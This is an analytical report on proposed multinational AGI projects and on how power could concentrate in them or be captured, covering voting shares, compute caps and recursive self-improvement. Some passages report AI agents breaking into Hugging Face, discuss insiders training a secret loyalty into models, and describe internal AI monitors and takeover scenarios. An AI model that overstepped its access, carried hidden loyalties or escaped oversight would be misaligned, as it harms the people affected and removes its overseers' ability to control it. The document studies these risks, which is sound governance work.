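# Power concentration and capture in a single joint AGI project

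## What a single joint AGI project would be

A joint AGI project is a proposed arrangement in which several governments sponsor and oversee a single effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that effort has the only systems at the leading edge of the field. AGI here means an AI system, or a set of systems, that can do essentially all the economically useful cognitive work that people do, though some people use the term for much weaker systems. Researchers and campaigners have proposed designs for a joint project since at least 2023, mostly because they worry that companies and countries racing one another will cut corners on safety, or that the winner will dominate everyone else. The usual objection is that a project with no rivals might not be accountable to anyone.

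One government controls a national project, either by running the laboratory itself or by acting through a company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) covers this case. A US president might create such a project using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to accept national defense contracts. A joint project needs a treaty, which takes longer and gives other governments a say.

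### Weights, computing power and release

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose systems at a given moment. Each is a neural network, in practice a very long list of numbers and a procedure for combining them with the user's input. Developers start with random numbers. They run text through the network, measure how badly it predicts the next word or word fragment, adjust the numbers to reduce the error, and repeat this over trillions of fragments. Further training rewards good answers and completed tasks, and the numbers that result are called the model weights.

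Training compute is the count of arithmetic operations that all this takes, in units called FLOP (floating point operations). For the usual kind of network there is a common rule of thumb for the first stage:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of text fragments. A network with 100 billion weights and 2 trillion fragments of training text comes out at about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Two of the proposals below contain caps on everyone else's training, one at $10^{24}$ FLOP and the other at $10^{27}$. The gap between them is enormous in hardware terms. If one chip gets through $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, which is roughly right for Nvidia's H100, then 100,000 chips reach the lower figure in about seven hours and the higher one in a little over nine months.

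Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* estimates that training a model well beyond the current frontier would tie up hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. That many chips are hard to hide, and their production depends on only a few companies. The article notes that a single Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the most advanced lithography machines, and that ASML depends on one German firm for its mirrors.

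Copying a finished model is far easier. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without help from the people who trained it. Users already download open-weight models and run them on their own hardware, as CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* explains. The developer of a closed model keeps the file and sells access over the internet, so it can refuse a customer or switch the service off.

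Control also includes deployment decisions about who may use a system, for what, and from when. The US government has made such decisions without holding any model weights. According to Fortune (2026), export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of use for several weeks. Officials then found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the company had to postpone its general release and offer it in tiers with limited access.

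A party therefore controls an AI system if it holds the weights, has the chips to run them and decides on release, even if someone else legally owns the system. A thief with the weights and a handful of chips can run only a few copies. A company that has plenty of chips but lacks the weights has to train its own model. An exclusive mandate, under which only the joint project may train AI above a set level of computing power or capability, would forbid that.

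### How governments run something together

Governments create an international organization by treaty. The founding treaty, or charter, sets out its purposes, powers and organs, and the governments that join become its member states. Member states typically meet in full once a year or so and leave most decisions in between to a smaller governing board, which approves budgets and makes or confirms senior appointments. The secretariat, the permanent staff under a director, does the daily work and writes most of the papers the board votes on. Its officials owe their duty to the organization and, formally at least, take no instructions from their home governments. The host state, where the organization has its offices, signs an agreement with it on matters such as taxes and police access. Members usually also grant the organization immunity from lawsuits in national courts.

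At CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, each member state has one vote, while the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund weight votes largely by financial stake. When votes are weighted, requiring a supermajority, such as two thirds, can give the largest contributor a veto, even though the rule appears to restrain it. Suppose four states hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes out of 100. Under a simple majority, the three smaller states can together outvote the largest, by 60 to 40. Under a two-thirds rule, their 60 votes are not enough, so the largest state can block any proposal, though it still can't pass one alone.

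### Three designs

The most centralized design comes from Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), whose *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes one highly secure facility in a neutral country, such as Singapore, with an exclusive mandate to develop advanced AI. Signatory states would make cloud companies block every other training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP, and would restrict chip exports to countries that stay out or break the rules. Scientists would work in separate compartments, on machines cut off from the internet, under secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison. They would start with provably safe models about as capable as existing ones, and build more capable models only if that worked. The paper also describes a less secure variant, a coordinated network of fewer than ten labs.

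Hausenloy and colleagues do not examine who would check this facility. They propose no board, voting rule or outside inspector, and mention only in passing that an auditing mechanism could complement MAGIC. Miotti's *Taking control* (2025), which he wrote for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, gives the consortium more powers. MAGIC would set and update the cap on everyone else's training, and would therefore decide where its own monopoly begins. It would also maintain a "kill switch" for halting AI development or withdrawing models in an emergency. He promises democratic oversight but does not describe how it would work.

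In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a US-led coalition that would hire companies to develop AGI. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organization that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy in. Every country with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board of governors. Votes would be allocated by equity, with 52% going to the United States, and major decisions would require a larger majority. The project would hire one or more firms, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training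 runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would need the project's approval to train models above $10^{27}$ FLOP outside it. Non-members that respect this cap would get restricted access to the project's models and a share of the profits.

MacAskill thinks that most of the benefit comes from two features, a monopoly on AGI development and a limit on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. He expects many of the plan's specifics to be wrong, and he lists concentration of power among his main hesitations when he compares the project with well-regulated private development. The draft treaty is an interim one, and members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

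In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, proposes a looser arrangement, a network of nonprofit labs in several democracies. The labs would be independent of their governments but mostly publicly funded. An umbrella organization would coordinate them, set their safety standards and perhaps pool computing power and some of the money. The labs would work only on defenses against rogue AI systems (systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not any human meant them to), and their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. They would share results with one another and keep much of the work secret from everyone else. Bengio wants several labs partly to keep any one country or lab from dominating.

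Bengio recommends regulating AI development in general and proposes a network of labs alongside that regulation. He does not ask for the network to have an exclusive mandate, so it is not strictly a joint project in the sense used here. It is still a useful comparison because governments would pool money and research without putting everything in one place.

### Where things stand in late 2026

All of these designs are still proposals. Companies hold the frontier systems, and the diplomacy of the past few months has not changed that.

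Much of the recent activity followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies then signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories want the means to slow down, but The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* makes clear that they do not call for a stop or a pause. A joint project is a much bigger request than either.

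In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing for slower capability gains. Other industry leaders backed it within days. Developers then agreed to a White House accord that would put outside evaluators inside their labs, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column friendly to the accord. Evaluators can see what a company is doing, but they do not take over its weights, chips or release decisions.

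The talks between the United States and China are also modest. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the agreement to hold them ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the aims that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described before the November meeting in Shenzhen: to avoid misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models, keep human judgment in control and open a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. Joint development is not among them. After the meeting Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks includes this. The rivalry continues despite the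 talks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that on November 16 the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centers.

Some other initiatives resemble a joint AGI project but have different aims. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) describes an initiative by the United States and 16 other countries to speed up scientific discovery with AI and widen researchers' access to advanced computing. People often call proposals like MAGIC a "CERN for AI", and CERN itself signed up with the French company Mistral in October, but they plan to build a model for collider physics, CNA reported. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call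 for an international AI agency. The call is for common safety standards, testing and audits for AI that companies would still build.

Opinion has, if anything, moved away from a single project. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. In a late November post, OpenAI's leaders argued for shared limits on capability within a competitive industry, partly because they think competition keeps power from collecting in one organization. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* summarizes the post. They have a commercial interest in that answer, though it may still be right. By September, Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, was urging governments to ban superintelligence outright (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). The recent idea closest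 to MAGIC may be one that the researchers in Mint mention in passing. They mainly want a long pause in frontier training but would allow internationally governed "scientific preserves" for chips that can train models.

A treaty on AGI looks unlikely on this evidence. MacAskill would reply that an event can suddenly change political sentiment, and that governments in a hurry will adopt whatever design is ready.

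### Who might take control

Capture is control of an institution by a party whose interests differ from those the founders meant it to serve. The obvious candidate to capture a joint AGI project is its largest funder, which could use its share of the funding to gain votes and then control. A supplier or host state has physical leverage because it can withhold chips, cut the power or send police into the data center. The staff could also capture the project, since they know far more about the systems than the board members who supervise them, and their careers depend on the project's survival and growth. A small group inside the project, perhaps a director and a few engineers with access to the weights, could turn the systems to its own ends, for instance by training them to have a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group.

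One party can fill several of these roles. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would provide the most funding, host half the computing power, and be home to Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies he suggests might build the AGI.

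## The argument that one project would hold unprecedented power

Concentration of power here means that a few people can decide matters affecting very many others, who have little say and no practical way to stop them. Discussions of such power often fail to distinguish legal authority, capability and freedom from outside checks. Legal authority is a recognized right to make decisions that bind others. Capability is the ability to make something happen, with or without permission. An organization is free from outside checks if nobody outside it can block, undo or punish what it does.

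Legal authority and practical power don't always go together. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorize the use of force, and the UN Charter obliges every member state to carry out its decisions. But it has no forces of its own. The Charter's drafters expected states to sign agreements putting troops at the Council's disposal, but none ever has, so the Council relies on states that volunteer them. Any of its five permanent members can also veto a resolution. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, has practical power but little legal authority. AI developers everywhere would soon run short of chips if its factories stopped, but it has no right to give them orders. Its power also has limits, since it must obey Taiwanese law, US export rules restrict whom it can supply, and it relies on ASML for its most advanced machines.

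A joint AGI project could have both a treaty right to stop others from training competing systems and systems of its own that let it do things nobody else could. The main dispute is whether anyone outside the project could still check its power.

Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, lists concentration of power among strong actors as one of three kinds of catastrophic risk, alongside destructive chaos caused by weak actors and loss of control to rogue AIs. Reducing one of these risks can increase another. Keeping frontier AI in only one place makes it harder for a terrorist group to get, but gives more power to whoever runs that place.

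### From AGI to world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar, takes the worry to its furthest point. It is a short, unfinished research note, and it argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The developers have to choose a constitution for the AGI, meaning the written principles that it should follow. The obvious arrangement is for the project's governing board to have the final word wherever the text is unclear or someone wants to change it. The project then controls how its AGI behaves, and how the systems that come after it behave.
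2. AGI can do AI research, so it speeds up the arrival of better AI. If this "intelligence explosion" is large enough, the project soon has superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
3. Superintelligence gives the project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else if it chose to. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other militaries without bloodshed, or prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence.
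4. Unless others intervene quickly, the project decides what happens next for the whole world. It could give the power away, for instance by publishing the model weights, but that would be its own choice.

Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but admits that nobody knows how fast one would be, how long it would last, or how much the leading project could achieve without outside suppliers. It argues that nobody can rule out the extreme case, and that the stakes justify planning for it.

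### Whether the board would control the AI

The argument assumes that developers can align an AGI, or make it reliably follow the constitution they give it. They can't yet do this with existing systems, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. If alignment failed in a joint project, the board would lose control of its own systems rather than gain power over the world, and that risk calls for different safeguards.

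Even if the AI systems behaved well, a governing board that meets a few times a year would control them through several layers of people and systems, and would see almost none of their work or its monitoring directly. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives Anthropic's own figures for August 2026, when about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. It analyzed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked roughly one in 47,000. A separate system checks transcripts afterward and flags around 100,000 a week, and people look at about 50 of the most serious cases.

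So the board has final legal authority, but much of the capability lies with the people who train the systems and run the monitors. This weakens the claim that the board would rule the world, but it doesn't address concerns about the project as a whole, which would still hold the power. The board also doesn't need to have the final word. Founders could write a constitution that tells the AI to refuse certain orders from everyone, including the board, though somebody would still have to decide who may amend it.

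### How fast AI would have to improve

A world government is only plausible if AGI leads to much stronger systems within a short time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the feedback loop that would have to drive this. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute that developers need to reach a given level of capability. In the basic version of the model, progress keeps accelerating without any growth in staff or chips if

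$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

where $r$ is the proportional gain in efficiency from a proportional increase in research effort, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is how strongly capability responds to efficiency. To see why 1 is the threshold, suppose the product is 0.6. An initial gain then leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large, then to one 0.36 times as large, and the total levels off at two and a half times the original. Above 1 it never levels off.

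Cunningham and colleagues put $r$ at about 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ at about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. The remaining term therefore has to exceed $1/6.5$, or 0.15, so each extra ECI point has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

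Nobody has directly measured the actual gain, which is the crucial term, but the paper roughly estimates it at 9% a point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speed-up. Spread over 16 points, that is $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$, or 9% a point. The paper calls the fourfold figure "very likely to be an overestimate", so the loop may be even weaker. But the loop was probably getting stronger over the period, because recent models help researchers much more than early ones did.

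Mint reports that, by Anthropic's own index of automated research, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. The company compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks.

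The index also measures who does the work, and AI's share can rise steeply while research speeds up only a little. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

More recently, METR, the nonprofit where Cunningham works, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic between August and October and had access to unpublished results. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share. These estimates call for caution because the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to verify, the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and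 the public report lacks most of the evidence METR considered most useful, which Anthropic removed.

A near doubling is possible even with a loop below the threshold. At 9% a point, the product of the three terms is about 0.6, and a loop of that strength can multiply gains two and a half times before they level off. Together, the two studies suggest that AI is speeding up AI research quite a lot, but they don't show a runaway process. This offers little reassurance, because the most important number in the calculation is uncertain and probably rising.

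Several things could slow the loop. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while final training runs used 10%. A project that pooled several countries' chips would be less constrained by this than any existing company. Data might also run short, and local opposition has already stopped some data centers.

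They also think acceleration is more likely in narrow areas where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics. This matters for the world-government argument because most of Forethought's examples, such as automating the economy or building an army, require much broader abilities, including dealing with factories, supply chains and people. But hacking is mostly software, so a project could become dangerously good at attacking computer networks well before it could do the rest.

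### How large a lead would be

The argument depends on the leading project pulling far ahead of other developers, as well as on fast progress. If several developers accelerate together, none of them gains a decisive advantage.

Current leads are short. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, or about 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day in that period, it counted back to the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better than the best open model available that day. If the open model must score strictly higher than the earlier leading model, the lag is six months.

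The true gap is probably wider, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month gap nearly eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October.

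A leading company's closest rivals are other companies with closed models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 points of one another in March on a chess-style rating based on people's votes between pairs of answers. By the standard chess formula, the 22-point gap between first and fourth place means voters would prefer the leader's answer about 53% of the time. Casual voters may miss differences that matter for research or war, but a lead this small is far from domination.

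A short lead can grow if only the leader speeds up. Suppose a project is four months ahead and starts improving twice as fast as everyone else. After a year it will be sixteen months ahead, measured at the others' pace. Competition makes this less likely today, because rival companies build their own research tools and similar abilities appear in open models a few months later.

An exclusive mandate would remove that pressure. Epoch AI estimates that recent Chinese open models such as Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each took between $4 \times 10^{24}$ and $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. The MAGIC proposal's cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP would have made all of them illegal. MacAskill's cap of $10^{27}$ FLOP would allow training runs more than a hundred times larger than these, so competitors could keep training larger models for some time before they reached it.

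After that, other developers could improve their models only through better algorithms, while the project could also keep enlarging its training runs. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If that growth continued inside the project and the cap stayed fixed, the gap would widen by about 9 or 10 ECI points a year, based on their figure for the effect of compute. That is more than the gap between open and closed models today. The arithmetic is crude and chip supplies might not keep up, but it shows that a legal limit on everyone else would be enough for the project to pull a long way ahead, even without an intelligence explosion.

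It is harder to judge whether a long lead would amount to a decisive strategic advantage. Technical superiority doesn't automatically make other countries obey. The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it couldn't prevent the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. AGI, unlike an atomic bomb, could help design its successor. Cunningham and colleagues think that in a self-sustaining acceleration, small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in power, and that political elites might use a temporary spike in power to capture institutions. They don't model either possibility.

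### Who could stop it in time

The conclusion of the world-government argument might not hold, since other actors might check the project before its lead becomes decisive. Forethought thinks a private company would be the easiest to stop. Its home government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over. A government project has no such authority above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold components for making chips, and demand access to the model weights in return for backing down.

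A coalition would be harder to threaten because it would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and it might contain the entire chip supply chain. MacAskill's nine founding members cover much of that chain, although Taiwan, where TSMC has its main factories, isn't one of them. Including the countries that make the machines and components strengthens the project, but it also removes some of the best means outsiders have of restraining it.

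Forethought nevertheless favors a coalition over a single government, because if one member became more authoritarian, the others could oppose it from inside. Giving up outside checks for internal ones is reasonable only if the internal ones work. They would do little if the members couldn't see what the project was doing, or if one member could overrule the rest.

### Legitimacy

Some people would object to a project this powerful even if they trusted everyone who ran it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree if someone else could interfere in their life at will, even if that never happens. A slave with a kind master, for example, is still unfree. On this view, a project that could take over the world would wrong other people by putting them at its mercy, and good behavior afterwards wouldn't fully repair that. Persuading people or selling them something useful doesn't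 wrong them in this way, because they can say no.

People in power usually depend on others for money, labor or votes, and this limits what they do. A project whose AI systems could do nearly all the work would need other people much less. It would also attract people who want power for its own sake, and some of them would be good at getting it.

An international coalition would partly address this concern, since more people would have some say than if one company or country ran the project. But a government can sign a treaty without its citizens having agreed to anything like what the project later becomes. Real consent would need public debate and continuing oversight, and a rapid intelligence explosion might leave very little time for either. Slower progress would make consent easier to get, and AI tools might help people deliberate.

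Splitting the work among several projects would also limit the power of any one of them, as long as they didn't collude. Alternatively, one project could train the models and license many companies to adapt and sell them, though whoever granted the licenses could withdraw them. This doesn't prove that a single project is wrong overall. Several competing developers might find it harder to agree on high safety standards, which could also harm people if things go badly.

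Forethought defends a coalition of democracies over a worldwide democracy partly by comparing how many people each would represent. Going from one dictator to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by the military or a strong leader. In the countries most likely to join, the figure was 31%, which is lower but not negligible. The argument from numbers is a fairly good measure of how many different values the project would reflect, but it doesn't answer the objection about consent, since the billions of people without a vote would still be at the project's mercy.

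### What remains if progress is slow

Even if AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace, without runaway self-improvement, a joint project with an exclusive mandate would be the only supplier of a technology that hospitals, banks and armies had come to rely on. It could raise prices, refuse customers, or attach political conditions to access. Its customers would have no comparable alternative, whereas customers could turn to other companies when export controls restricted two of Anthropic's models this year.

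This monopoly would be a serious concentration of power, but it wouldn't necessarily lead to a world government. Member states would still have their own armies, courts and tax revenues. They would have time to notice abuses and renegotiate the treaty, and if that failed they could leave and start a competing project.

Leaving the project would become harder the longer the mandate lasted. If training compute kept growing at its past rate inside the project while everyone else stayed at a fixed cap, everyone else would be 27 to 31 ECI points behind after three years. That is nearly the gap between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three years apart. A departing member would have to close that gap on its own unless it could take a copy of the weights.

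## Control by the largest funder

Funder capture occurs when a government that pays for much of a joint project uses its money to run the project for its own ends. For example, the largest funder might have the project favor its own armed forces, or withhold a model from a member with which it has a trade dispute. Paying more usually brings more say, and that alone isn't capture. The funder can exert control through formal votes, private pressure on the managers, or threats to stop paying. A charter can limit votes precisely, but it is harder to write rules against private pressure or late payments.

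### Vote share and voting power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often a member's vote matters. To calculate it, list every combination of members that could pass a proposal. A member is decisive in a combination if the proposal would fail without it. The index is the member's share of all the decisive positions:

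$$\beta_i = \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}$$

where $d_i$ is the number of combinations in which member $i$ is decisive.

In the earlier example, four states have 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes, and seven combinations of them have the more than 50 votes needed to pass a proposal by simple majority. A state is decisive in a combination if the combination would fall short without it. When the states with 40 and 30 votes vote together, both are decisive. If the state with 20 votes joins them, only the largest is decisive, because it needs just one of the other two, while those two have exactly 50 votes between them. The seven combinations contain twelve decisive positions: five for the largest state, three each for the states with 30 and 20 votes, and one for the smallest, so the state with 30 votes has no more power than the state with 20.

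Under a two-thirds rule there are only ten decisive positions, and the largest state still has five of them, so its index rises from 42% to 50% with the same number of votes. The index of the state with 20 votes falls from 25% to 10%.

The index treats every combination as equally likely, which is unrealistic because allies tend to vote together. This makes it a poor way to predict who will win a particular vote, though it is still useful for checking what a voting rule allows.

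### The votes in MacAskill's plan

MacAskill's plan for Forethought gives the United States 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% goes to countries "in good standing", which include non-members that stay below the cap on training. Half of that 10% is split equally among the countries and half by population. Other countries and companies can buy the remaining 23% in stages.

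Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. For these decisions, its Banzhaf index is 100% and everyone else's is zero. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. They include which company gets the contract, what limits apply to the AI's constitution, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and whether to amend the treaty.

All other decisions, including some important ones, fall under the simple majority rule. MacAskill's list of major decisions leaves out the annual budget, the appointment of managers, and changes to the $10^{27}$ FLOP cap, which he lets the project adjust. On a plain reading, the United States alone could therefore tighten the limit on every other member's training, though he may not have intended this.

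On a two-thirds vote, the United States needs 14.7 more points. The other founders have 15, which is just enough if practically all of them agree. If each of the four groups of shareholders votes as a bloc, six combinations can pass a proposal, and the United States is decisive in all six. Its Banzhaf index is 60%. The other founders and the buyers have 20% each, even though the buyers hold about 50% more points. The countries in good standing have no power, because their 10 points can't get the United States to two thirds, and either of the other blocs can do so without them. Nothing can pass if the United States opposes it, since the other shareholders together have only 48 points.

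These figures assume that all 100 points carry votes. But companies can buy equity without getting a vote, and MacAskill doesn't specify whether their shares still count toward the voting total. If they don't, the American share of the vote rises as companies buy more equity. It reaches two thirds once companies hold 22 of the 23 points for sale, because $52/78 = 2/3$.

It is also unclear whether the reserved 10% carries votes. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, but much of this equity would go to countries that haven't joined. If it carries no votes, companies need to hold only 12 of the 23 points for the United States to reach two thirds of the votes. Unsold shares might not count either, in which case the United States would start with enough votes to make every major decision alone.

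| Shares that count | Total points | US share | Extra points the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Companies hold 22 of the 23 points for sale, and their shares drop out | 78 | 66.7% | None |
| Reserved shares carry no votes, and countries buy all 23 points | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Reserved shares carry no votes, and companies hold 12 of the 23 points | 78 | 66.7% | None |
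| Reserved shares carry no votes, and nobody has bought any of the 23 points | 67 | 77.6% | None |

A member with two thirds of the votes could rewrite the treaty and loosen the limits on the AI's constitution. MacAskill wants those limits partly so that the AI won't be loyal to any single country.

The main text of MacAskill's proposal guards against this by also requiring two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. The United States would then have to persuade five other founders however many votes it had, and any four founders could block a decision even if they owned very little equity. But he leaves this condition out of the draft treaty. Without it, the United States and a single country that had bought 15 of the points for sale could together pass a major decision against all eight other founders.

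The founders' condition restrains the United States more reliably than the two-thirds vote does, because it depends on how many countries agree rather than on who buys shares. But it doesn't apply to ordinary decisions, and the eight other founders all have close security ties with the United States, so five of them might agree to something they disliked.

### How Intelsat limited the American vote

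The founders of Intelsat, which MacAskill uses as a model, dealt with the same problem in 1964. Each member's voting power was based on its quota, meaning its share of the costs, which depended on its expected use of the satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) puts the initial American quota at 60.1%. The treaty's annex, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists it as 61.0%, and the quotas add up to 100% only with that figure. New members would dilute everyone's quota, but their combined quota was capped at 17%, so the American quota couldn't fall below about 50.6% (83% of 61%).

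Ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, which the United States had on its own. For fourteen kinds of decision, the votes in favor had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 points. The United States had 61 points, so it needed another 12.5 from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the United States also had to win over some Europeans. If the members hadn't agreed after sixty days, the required margin fell to 8.5 points for some decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches. The United States could then go ahead with just those three allies, at least until new members diluted their quotas. A quorum also required 8.5 points beyond the largest vote, so the United States couldn't hold a valid meeting alone.

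Intelsat's rule always required the largest member to win the same number of points from others, whereas under a two-thirds rule a member needs fewer outside votes as its share grows, and eventually needs none. A fixed margin like Intelsat's would close the gap in MacAskill's draft, because the United States would still need allied votes even if companies bought all the shares for sale.

Intelsat's members also protected more routine decisions than MacAskill's draft does. The fourteen protected matters included the main budget categories, contracts above $500,000, the rules of procedure, and the manager's pay. A large funder can have a lot of influence over a project through its budget and contracts, and MacAskill's draft requires only a simple majority for most such decisions.

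However, the manager was the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company that the US government set up. COMSAT also cast the American votes. It drew up the annual programs and budgets, recommended which type of satellite to build, and chose the contractors unless the governing committee directed otherwise. The other members could reject its proposals, but COMSAT decided what they voted on.

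Forethought notes that the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. Perhaps the United States compromised before meetings to avoid a split, or perhaps the others saw little point in voting against a member with 61% of the vote. The voting record is consistent with either explanation.

### Influence without votes

The best evidence on private pressure comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble on condition that they change their policies. The United States has only about 17% of the votes there, which is enough to veto the few decisions that need 85% but not ordinary loans.

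In *Controlling Institutions*, the political scientist Randall Stone argues that the United States can control the IMF when it cares enough. Because the IMF has a weak executive board and a strong management, an American official who persuades the managers can shape a loan before the other countries' representatives on the board vote on it. Stone thinks that other members tolerate this because it keeps the United States involved, and that the arrangement works only if the United States intervenes sparingly. If it intervenes too often, the IMF loses legitimacy and becomes less useful to everyone, including the United States.

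Stone's evidence includes IMF archives, interviews with staff and board members, and IMF records of the conditions it set, waived or enforced. He examines the size of loans, their conditions, and what happened when borrowers broke the terms. He also studies five crises: Mexico in 1994–95, Indonesia and South Korea in 1997, Russia in 1998 and Argentina in 2001. If the theory is right, American influence should appear as exceptions to the rules, and only for important countries that urgently need money. *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, a related paper by Stone, found this pattern. Important countries that were vulnerable enough to ask Washington for help got fewer conditions, while the IMF had broad freedom in ordinary cases.

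UN members elect ten countries to two-year terms on the Security Council, during which those countries' votes become more valuable to the great powers. *Global horse trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) compared countries on and off the Council, using data on 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. It found that temporary members were more likely to take part in IMF programs, even after controlling for economic, political and country-specific factors. It also found some evidence that the IMF set them fewer conditions. Other research found a similar pattern in World Bank projects.

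This is fairly strong evidence that politics affects lending, because a country doesn't usually become poorer just as it joins the Council. It doesn't show who did the favor, or whether anyone explicitly traded a loan for a vote. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to answering these questions by examining how Council members voted between 1960 and 2015. American allies that voted with the United States got more direct US aid, whereas less friendly countries that voted the same way got IMF loans. Temporary members that voted against the United States got neither reward.

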